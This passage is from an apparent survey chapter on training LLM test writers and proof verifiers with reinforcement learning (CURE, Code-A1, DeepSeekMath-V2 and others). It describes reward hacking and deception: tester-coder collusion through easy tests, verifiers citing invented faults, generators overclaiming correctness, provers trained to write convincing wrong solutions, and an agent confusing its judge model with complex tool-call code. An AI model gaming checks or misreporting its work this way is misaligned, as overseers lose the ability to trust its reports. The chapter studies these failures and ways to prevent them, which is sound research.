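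With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished the whole build. Some tasks that had needed an evaluator with the older model no longer did, so using one only added cost. In harder builds, the evaluator still found gaps. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After the next round of work, it found that the recording button switched on and off without recording any sound. Claude couldn't hear the music, so the evaluator was less useful for judging how it sounded.

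## Training a test writer against a coder

Anthropic's engineer made an evaluator stricter by rewriting its prompt. Training goes further by changing the model itself, but it moves the model towards whatever behaviour earns reward. When one model, the coder, writes programs and another, the tester, writes tests for them, the two simplest ways to reward the tester both fail.

If the tester earns reward when code passes, it can write tests that check very little. For the late-fee function, it might check only that a payment made on time has no fee, which almost any program gets right. If the tester earns reward when code fails, it can write wrong tests, such as one that requires a fee of £21 on £1,000 paid ten days late when the right fee is £20. Every correct program would fail that test. A useful test passes right programs and fails wrong ones, so the reward has to depend on which programs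 are right, and that information has to come from outside the two models.

### How CURE compares programs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, their system, CURE, has the model write 16 programs and 16 tests, each test with an input and an expected output. The model writes the tests from the problem description alone. CURE runs every program on every test and records the results in a table, with a row for each program and a column for each test. After training, it uses the same kind of table to answer new problems, choosing the program that passes the most tests.

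To find out when this picks a right program, take one right program and one wrong one, and compare them on a single test. The result depends on three probabilities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p*ᵤ | The chance that a generated test is right, meaning that its expected output is correct |
| *p*₀₁ | The chance that the wrong program passes a right test |
| *p*₀₀ | The chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test |

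A right program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It therefore gains a point on the wrong program when the test is right and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, with probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀. Otherwise the two programs tie. The right program's average lead per test is

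*μ* = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀.

Here are two cases that differ only in *p*₀₀:

| | *p*ᵤ | *p*₀₁ | *p*₀₀ | Points gained per test | Points lost per test | *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program rarely passes wrong tests | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Wrong program usually passes wrong tests | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

In the first case, more tests help identify the right program. Even though four in ten tests are wrong, the right program is ahead about 91% of the time after 16 tests and almost always after 100. In the second case, more tests favour the wrong program. This is hard to see with a few tests, but after 10,000 it would be ahead more than 99% of the time.

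CURE proves that if *μ* is positive, the chance that the right program is not ahead after *m* tests is at most *e* to the power of −*μ*²*m*/8. This bound is cautious, and for *μ* = 0.22 it guarantees a 95% chance of being ahead only after about 500 tests.

### What shared errors do to the formula

The proof requires that the tests be independent of one another once the two programs are fixed, and that *p*₀₀ be low. Shared errors undermine both conditions.

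A wrong program passes a wrong test only if it produces the same wrong output that the test expects. This is unlikely to happen by accident if the output is a long number, but quite likely if the answer is yes or no, since there is only one wrong answer. It is also likely if the program and the test contain the same mistake, such as the misread date in the payments example, in which case *p*₀₀ is close to 1.

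A misreading also makes the tests' errors correlated. If the model puts the month first in one test, it will probably do so in the next, so 100 such tests contain little more information than one. Averaging *μ* over many problems can hide a misreading. Suppose *μ* is 0.30 on nine problems and −0.50 on a tenth, which the model has misunderstood. The average is 0.22, as in the first case above, but on the tenth problem 100 tests would put the wrong program about 50 points ahead.

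*CoSPlay* (2026), a method that improves programs and tests together without training, tries to break up this kind of false agreement by replacing tests that few programs pass. It treats tests that no program passes more carefully, because they may be wrong or may correctly expose a bug that all the programs share.

### CURE's reward for a single test

During training, CURE counts a program as right if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem. The software can then reward each generated test with an estimate of its contribution to *μ*. If every right program passes the test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any right program fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. With two right programs and two wrong ones, the rewards include these:

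| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misses one faulty program | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes everything | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fails everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the wrong programs | 0 | 2 | −2 |

(The formula printed in the paper multiplies over all the programs, which would rule out any positive reward. The explanation next to it makes clear that only the right programs should count.)

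A test gets no reward if it is empty or if it expects an invented answer that no program produces. Training compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so a test with an invented answer is penalised only if other tests for that problem get a higher reward.

The coder's reward is the number of supplied tests that its program passes. Generated tests don't affect this reward, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests. CURE needs no reference program (a solution known to be correct), but the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that it still depends on outside answers. Both rewards depend on the supplied tests, much as Eureka's search depended on a human-written fitness function.

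Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two general Qwen models on 4,500 competition problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| | 7B model, before and after | 14B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a correct expected output | 27.3%, 60.0% | 40.2%, 82.9% |
| Programs right on the first try | 30.2%, 34.5% | 35.8%, 42.1% |
| Right program chosen from 16 | 36.5%, 45.8% | 45.2%, 53.8% |

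The tests' accuracy rose far more than the accuracy of the choices, partly because choosing can't help when all 16 programs are wrong. Some of the accurate tests were probably also too easy, since CURE's prompt encourages the model to pick an input whose output it can work out reliably.

In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced CURE's reward with a simpler one, which was 1 if all correct programs passed the test and 0 otherwise. After training with this reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect tests, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. Only the reward differed between these runs, so this is good evidence that the tester's reward affects how well its tests find faults. Training the model only to write code did not make its tests more accurate.

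### Code-A1 and the risk of collusion

CURE's tester doesn't read the programs, so it can't aim a test at a particular bug. A tester that reads the program could, but it could also copy the program's behaviour into the expected output. If the coder is rewarded for passing generated tests, it would then earn full reward even when the program is wrong. A single model in both roles might gain more reward as the coder than it loses as the tester. This is a form of collusion, in which both roles benefit from easy tests instead of correct work.

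Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, tried to prevent collusion by training two models with opposed rewards. Both start as copies of the same Qwen coding model. Each step of training goes like this:

1. The coder writes eight programs for a question.
2. For each program, the tester reads the question and the code, then writes eight suites of five tests.
3. The software runs every test input on a reference program. It drops duplicates and inputs that crash the reference program, and replaces any wrong expected output with the correct one.
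4. It runs the coder's program on the remaining tests, along with stored tests that earlier programs failed on the same question.
5. The coder earns more for passing tests. The tester earns more when the program fails them, and also for tests that were right without correction.

The tester's reward is the average of two parts. One is the share of its tests that were valid as written. The other measures difficulty:

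(share of stored tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1) / 2.

Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. Three possible suites would earn these rewards:

| Suite | Valid as written | New tests passed | Difficulty | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with correct answers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Hard, with mostly correct answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
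| Hard, with five wrong answers | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Because of the corrections, the coder never loses reward for disagreeing with a wrong answer. The validity part of the reward encourages the tester to work out correct answers. When Wang, Yan and colleagues put all the weight on validity, the tester wrote trivial tests. When they put it all on difficulty, training became unstable, and the smallest model's score for test quality fell from 7.14 to 3.94. The score is the accuracy of the tests multiplied by the share of deliberate faults they catch. These two extremes correspond to the empty tests and the wrong tests described at the start of this section.

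The store of past failures, called the Mistake Book, keeps the coder from bringing back bugs it has already fixed. A test enters the store when a program fails it and leaves once later programs have passed it often enough. Without the store, the smallest model's average coding score fell from 56.95 to 55.78.

In one example, the coder had to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its program could return the same set twice, but it passed the dataset's tests and those that the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester wrote a test that exposed the bug, with the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0. The only correct answer is the set −2, 1, 1, which the program returns twice.

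The next table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks. In the self-play version, one model is both the coder and the test writer, and it writes the tests without reading the code.

| Model size | Before training | Dataset's tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

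Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led the dataset's tests by only 0.35 to 1.01 points, so another training run might change the order. The paper describes the dataset's tests as human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, which its creators call synthetic. The result therefore doesn't establish that Code-A1 beats tests written by people.

Most of this small lead did not depend on the contest between the models. A new 1.5B coder trained with tests from the finished tester as a fixed reward scored 56.75, just below the full system's 56.95.

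On a separate benchmark, the accuracy of the 7B model's tests rose from 28.7% to 37.2%. An agent that used this tester on a new task, without a reference program to correct its answers, would still get many wrong tests.

### UTRL, ACE and TCS

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, an earlier system that also trains two models against each other. Its tester is given only the task. UTRL discards tests that the reference program fails, then rewards the tester for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. If three of five tests remain and four of six programs fail at least one of them, this part of the reward is 4/6.

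A second part of the reward is the number of valid tests divided by the number written or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum is there to keep the test writer from scoring well by writing only one easy test. If it were 10, a single valid test would earn 0.1 instead of 1.

The two models take turns training. After the coder's first round, the share of its programs that the tester caught fell from 0.626 to 0.375. More training for the tester raised it to 0.447, but a third round did not notably improve it. UTRL's coder solved 15.3% of a set of competition problems, close to the 15.9% it reached when it trained on the dataset's tests. It stayed below 12% when the reward came from tests written by GPT-4o. *ATGen* (2025) takes a similar approach and trains its tester on programs that pass the tester's current tests but fail a trusted suite.

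Lee, Hwang and Lee also compared UTRL with CURE, training both from the same 7B model on the same problems. They then used each system's tests to pick the best of 32 programs written by a different model. UTRL's tests picked a correct program for 14.1% of the problems, CURE's for 9.7%, and the dataset's own tests for 21.0%. UTRL's advantage over CURE can't be credited to using two models, because UTRL also uses reference programs and a different reward, and it writes whole suites of tests while CURE writes one test at a time.

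In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the tester writes only inputs, so its tests can't contain wrong expected outputs. The software records whether each program finishes normally, crashes or runs too long. A test counts as good if some programs fail on it and others don't, and as bad if every program finishes normally. If every program fails, the software discards the test because the input may be invalid.

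In the payments example, ACE would count the input 17/04/2026 as good if only some of the 16 programs read the month first, since only those would crash. If all 16 did, they would all crash, and ACE would discard the one test that reveals the mistake.

ACE uses one model with two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one for each role. The coder trains on its own best programs. To qualify, a program must pass at least 80% of the dataset's tests, which have expected outputs, and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs. Huang, Yu and Wei warn that the coder could learn to catch every error and keep running, which would hide crashes without fixing anything. The dataset's tests would reveal this only where they cover the inputs that cause those crashes.

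After five rounds, a small Qwen model's first-try success rate rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on one set of competition problems and from 32.4% to 37.5% on another. It is unclear how much the trained tester contributed. In experiments that removed one part of the system at a time, replacing the trained tester with random tests lowered the score on the first set from 34.8% to 30.7%. But the full system's 34.8% is itself below the untrained model's 41.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

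In TCS, from *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes code and then reads it to write tests, which is the arrangement Code-A1 was designed to avoid. But the reward for its code depends only on the dataset's tests, so writing easy tests doesn't increase that reward.

TCS trains the tester in two stages. In the first, the tester earns reward for any new test that the reference program passes. In the second, it earns reward only if the reference program passes the test and a particular wrong program fails it. When trained with the second reward from the start, the tester hardly ever earned any reward and learned little for many steps. Training with only the first reward produced tests that helped little in choosing programs.

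Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove a result like CURE's but count every wrong test in favor of the wrong program, which amounts to setting *p*₀₀ to 1. Under this stricter assumption, the first case above has a margin of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so their proof gives no guarantee even though *μ* is positive.

### Separate objectives, separate weights and outside answers

The five systems differ in several ways at once:

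| System | Models | Tester reads the code | Source of the coder's reward | What tests are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | One | No | Dataset's tests | Programs that pass the dataset's tests |
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | Generated tests, after correction | Reference program |
| UTRL | Two | No | Generated tests that the reference program passes | Reference program |
| ACE | One, with two adapters | No | Dataset's tests and absence of crashes | Other candidate programs |
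| TCS | One | Yes | Dataset's tests | Reference program |

The strongest case is for giving the tester its own objective. In CURE, Code-A1 and TCS, changing only the tester's reward affected the quality of its tests, and rewarding validity alone led to weaker tests in all three. A tester needs a reward for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, whether or not it shares weights with the coder.

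There is much less evidence that separate weights help. Code-A1's 1.5B coder averaged 56.95 when its tester could read the code and 55.00 when it couldn't. The self-play version, which used one model and no access to the code, averaged 55.88. So two models did no better than one without access to the code, and Code-A1's advantage appears to come from reading the code.

Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that the tester can safely read the coder's code only if the two are separate models. But they didn't test one model in both roles with access to the code, so they didn't measure collusion between the roles. Collusion isn't certain, because if training adjusts the tests using only the tester's reward, an easy test still lowers that reward, whatever the same model gains as the coder. TCS shows that one model can read the code and improve in both roles, at least when generated tests don't affect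 the coder's reward.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy of their 1.5B model only to write tests. They used this specialist's tests, and separately those of the jointly trained model, to choose among the joint model's programs. With the joint model's own tests, they chose a correct program for 20.52% of problems in one set and 27.47% in another, compared with 18.79% and 25.94% with the specialist's. Sharing weights did not stop the tester from finding the coder's errors. The researchers attribute the joint model's advantage to its stronger coder, which gives the tester harder mistakes to practise on.

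Studies of other pairs of roles disagree on whether one model should play both. In *MetaAgent-X* (2026), one role designs a team of agents and the other carries out the work. A shared model solved 40.0% of the problems in one mathematics competition and 33.3% in another, while separate models solved 33.3% and 26.7%. Each set had 30 problems, so the shared model solved two more in each. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which concerns answers about images, separately trained models improved their answers more than a single model that played both generator and critic. The single model's final critiques were right 62.9% of the time during training, slightly less often than its first judgements (66.0%).

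Every system in the table uses outside answers, so none of them can show whether opposed rewards alone would keep a tester's tests correct. In one experiment with Code-A1, the tester wrote only inputs, and the reference program supplied every expected output. The coder's average fell only slightly, from 56.95 to 56.59, but the tester's quality score dropped from 7.14 to 2.43. The coder could evidently learn almost as much when the tester chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs.

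CURE came closest to removing outside answers. It stopped training a finished 4B tester and used that model's tests as the only reward for a 14B coder. The coder improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. But the tester had earlier learned from supplied tests, and since it was no longer being trained, it couldn't adapt to make the coder's work easier. Training both models from the start with no trusted tests or programs would be a much harder trial. Systems that judge written proofs, such as DeepSeekMath-V2, face a related difficulty because they have no reference program to run.

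A tester could also learn to catch only the mistakes of the coder it trained with. *LLM-Based Test Generation* therefore recommends freezing the tester and trying it on new tasks, errors from independent sources and programs by other families of models. In one encouraging case, tests from CURE's 4B tester, which had never trained on GPT-4o-mini's programs, were better for choosing among them than GPT-4o-mini's own tests, by an average of 5.5 percentage points over five benchmarks. With the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage was 1.8 points.

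## Training a verifier of reasoning and checking the verifier

CURE and Code-A1 can check a test by running a program, but a proof written in ordinary language can't be run. Comparing final answers helps little, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language.

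*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, that works on ordinary proofs. A generator writes proofs, a verifier finds their faults and scores them, and a meta-verifier judges whether the verifier's reasons are sound.

### How a right score can hide a wrong reason

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0. The verifier learned to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and give a score. If it followed the required format, its reward was

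1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|.

If the experts scored a proof 0, the verifier receives 1 point for also scoring it 0, 0.5 points for scoring it 0.5, and no points for scoring it 1.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* checks only the cases 1, 2 and 3. An expert gives it 0, because three cases don't establish a general claim. If a verifier also gives it 0, but wrongly claims that 3² + 3 isn't 12, it still earns the full reward. A generator that followed this advice would change correct arithmetic and still not prove the general claim.

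To close the loophole, mathematicians also marked a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these marks, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The verifier now earns 1 × 0 = 0 if it invents an arithmetic error, and 1 × 1 = 1 if it points out the missing general argument.

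The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, part of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than from better explanations. The verifier's own scores for proofs were only as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier's reward depends only on matching the experts' marks, so, like the verifier, it could give an analysis the right mark for a bad reason. The risk may be smaller for the meta-verifier, since reviewing reported faults is easier than finding them from scratch.

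### Rewards for honest self-assessment

At first, the generator's reward was the verifier's score for its proof. The generator could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore made the generator add an assessment to every proof and rewarded both parts:

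0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof's score|) × quality of the self-analysis.

The verifier scores both the proof and the quality of the self-analysis, since by this stage it has also learned meta-verification. The table gives some worked examples.

| Proof's score | Generator's own score | Self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Invented faults | 0 |
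| 0 | 0 | Real faults | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Sound | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | Sound | 1 |

For any given proof, the generator earns the most reward by assessing it accurately. A better proof always earns more than a worse one, so the generator gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and accurately reporting its flaws.

However, an assessment counts as accurate if it agrees with the verifier. Suppose the generator finds a gap in its proof that the verifier misses. It can receive the full reward of 1 if it leaves out the gap and gives itself 1, but at most 0.88 if it gives itself 0.5, and 0.76 if it gives itself 0. The reward also doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. If the verifier has a 60% chance of giving the proof 1 and a 40% chance of giving it 0, and the analysis would get the same mark either way, the generator's average reward is highest when it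 gives itself 1.

Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, used a similar reward for mathematics problems with known answers:

| | Model calls its answer correct | Model calls its answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

This reward favours overclaiming more strongly. A model that is right with probability *p* receives an average reward of *p* if it calls its answer correct, and 0.25 + 0.25*p* if it calls its answer incorrect. Claiming success therefore gives the higher average reward whenever *p* is above one third.

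Early in training, the models labelled nearly all their answers correct, and their reward for self-assessment rose only because their answers were improving. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once the answers stopped improving quickly, the models began to detect their own mistakes. By the end, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model assessed 73.7% of its answers accurately, compared with 46.6% after training only on solving. It also solved slightly more problems (44.1% against 41.7%).

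Labeling every answer incorrect gives a baseline for these figures. The 7B model got 55.9% of its answers wrong, so the baseline would score 55.9%, and the model's 73.7% improves on that. On AIME, a hard competition, the smallest model judged 91.7% of its answers correctly, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so the baseline would have scored higher, at 95.4%.

### Replacing the human annotators

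As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, then checked every analysis that reported a fault by taking a vote across several meta-verifications.

Suppose there are eight analyses, and the software requires two confirmed analyses to mark a proof down. Three analyses report faults, and two of those give the proof a 0, the lowest score it receives. If the votes confirm both, the proof gets the label 0. If they confirm only one, the software discards the proof or sends it to an expert. If they confirm none of the faults reported in the three analyses, the proof gets the label 1.

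In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the faulty proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier earns reward for accepting it.

Results from another verifier suggest that repeated passes often miss the same flaws. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a model on experts' annotations of university-level proofs, then accepted a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. On 94 proofs held back from training, a single pass accepted 23% of the invalid ones. Requiring all eight passes to agree lowered this to 15%, but it would have fallen almost to zero if each pass had missed flaws independently.

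Mistakes on valid proofs show the same dependence. A single pass accepted 81.4% of these proofs, and 79.4% passed eight times in a row. If the mistakes were independent, only about 19% would have passed all eight. Repeating a check with the same model therefore helps, but much less than independent checks would.

### Separate objectives, shared weights

DeepSeek's verifier and generator are successive versions of one model, trained with different rewards. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. They then fine-tuned a model on selected outputs from both, and the next round's verifier started from that model. The final generator also did all the checking in the contests.

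A misconception could therefore pass back and forth between the two roles. The experts' scores could correct it in the early rounds, but later, when the model produced the labels, only the discarded or audited cases gave a chance to correct it.

The contest results show that the process worked well on the whole. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof:

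| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. Because people marked these proofs, the results are good evidence that the verifier's scoring led to valid proofs. They don't show how much of the success came from meta-verification or the self-assessment reward, since the contests tested the complete system.

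Other results in the paper are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems, but its own verifier graded the solutions, and the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier.

### Later tests of verdicts and reasons

Kong and colleagues measured how often models reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs and marked the errors. Models then judged each proof and explained their verdicts, and a separate model compared the explanations with the experts' notes. This separate model agreed with human markers 96.7% of the time, but its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has no expert's notes.

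| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Across 11 models and settings, requiring sound reasons lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's loophole therefore also matters for models that were not trained to match experts' scores.

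Kong and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. After training on verdicts alone, the model rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When also rewarded for sound reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted about the same share of valid proofs (66.1% against 65.5%). This supports DeepSeek's approach and, unlike DeepSeek's result, shows a gain in the verdicts themselves. But the comparison used only the 94 held-back proofs, so a difference of five points amounts to a few proofs at most.

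Both rewards made the model reject too many valid proofs. Before training, it had accepted 76.1% of them. The model learned to reject because most of the proofs the experts had annotated were faulty. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data fixed the problem.

Rewarding only the verdict can also ruin a verifier's reasoning. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a long analysis ending in "correct" or "incorrect" and rewarded only the final word. A random guess is right about half the time, so analyses with repeated phrases, loops or abrupt conclusions often earned reward, and the models then produced more of them. In the failures the researchers inspected, training usually collapsed within 5 to 10 steps after such text became visible.

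They prevented this by having another model read each analysis for signs of disorder and cancel the reward if it found any. The second model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis that invents a fault would still pass. Even so, this check made stable training possible. The largest verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

### Learning to solve by learning to verify

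DeepSeek trained for verification and generation in turn. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training models only on verification. The models answered mathematics problems, and software labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The models then earned reward only for correctly judging whether their own answers were right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

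The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems, and the average length of a solution in tokens.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating | Tokens after solving training | Tokens after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

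Training a model to verify answers worked about as well as training it to solve problems, and it led to shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better recognition of errors during reasoning. When they gave the 7B models partial solutions with planted mistakes, the model trained to verify recovered most often. Another likely reason is that judging an answer often requires working through the problem, so the model practises solving even though it isn't rewarded for it.

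The models trained to solve problems may be a weak baseline. After that training, Chen and colleagues' 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but Pan and colleagues list 73.8% for the same model before it. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they leave doubt about how much the training helped.

Training the smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their verification. When judging another model's solutions, the 1.5B model was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve, and 62.3% after learning to verify. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 68.8% after learning to solve and 69.5% after learning to verify. No one has shown that the effect holds for much larger models.

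The gain from alternating training is consistent with DeepSeek's design, in which one model is trained on both tasks with separate rewards. The 7B model averaged 40.3% with alternating training and 37.2% when every training step mixed both rewards. In all of these runs, known answers determined which judgements earned reward, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn to verify from its own judgements alone.

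### Provers told to deceive

An older approach trains the verifier against a model that tries to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one large model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

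For each problem, the software compared the verifier's scores for several solutions in the same role. If a solution scored above the group's average, its reward was the difference if its correctness suited the role, and minus the difference if it didn't. Solutions at or below the average got −1. For example, a sneaky solution that scored 2 above average would get 2 if it was wrong and −2 if it was right.

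After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, using the known answers as labels. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. Once a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power had trained on sneaky solutions, no attack on it succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

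Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became hard to follow. They use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable.

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out poor training settings. The result is relevant to DeepSeek's use of a single model because its generator, though never instructed to deceive, also earned reward when a verifier much like itself accepted its work.

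*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. A solver is trained only to get correct answers, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

In a small test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the older way. This prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

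### From proofs to agents

An agent working at a command line has to decide what to run and whether the result is good enough. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on a set of command-line tasks. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution, and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the outcome with the results of the agent's own checks.

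| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which its checks found an error | 61.4% |
| Reports of an error that were right | 92.7% |
| Reports of no error that were right | 51.5% |
| Correctly detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

When the checks reported no errors, the solution was correct only slightly more than half the time, partly because so many of the first solutions were wrong. The checks accepted 90.3% of correct solutions, so their main problem was accepting wrong ones. Even so, the work after the first solution raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 25.4 percentage points.

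Luo and colleagues then trained three small Qwen agents to check their solutions better. Each agent wrote a complete solution, which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, verified and repaired. If the result passed the official tests, they trained the agent to imitate GLM-5.2's verification and repair. This raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training the agents to imitate GLM-5.2's work from start to finish raised it by 4.5 to 8.6 points less, presumably because those examples show how to fix GLM-5.2's mistakes instead of the agent's own.

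Unlike DeepSeek's method, this method does not separately reward accurate checking. It uses the official tests to select which examples to keep, so the standard comes from outside the agent, as it does for the test writers.

Practice with tools may help a model judge reasoning steps. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that a model trained on tasks with many rounds of tool use judged steps better than models trained in other single areas. Across the models, though, those that solved problems better tended to judge steps worse (a correlation of −0.53).

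Agents can also learn to defeat a verifier that doesn't keep learning. In training runs described in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use everyday apps, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The code confused the judging model, which then approved incorrect work. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

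## Finding work that passes the check and fails the task

Auditing a check before use removes many faults, but some gaps remain. A gap does little harm as long as nothing pushes the agent towards it. The payments verifier would pass a table that puts every payment in January, because the totals would still add up, but an agent trying to sort payments by date has no reason to produce such a table.

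When software keeps whatever passes a check, most of the results it keeps can be wrong. Suppose one attempt in 200 solves a hard task, while one in 100 passes the check without solving it. A single attempt will probably fail the check, but if the agent keeps trying until something passes, two out of three accepted results will be wrong. Training a model to pass the check has a similar effect. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

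### Blind spots, shortcuts and weakened checks

Work can pass its check and still fail the task for quite different reasons:

| Cause | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest blind spot | The agent makes a mistake that the check also misses | The work is a real attempt, the tests are intact, and the agent's reasoning shows no doubt about the faulty part |
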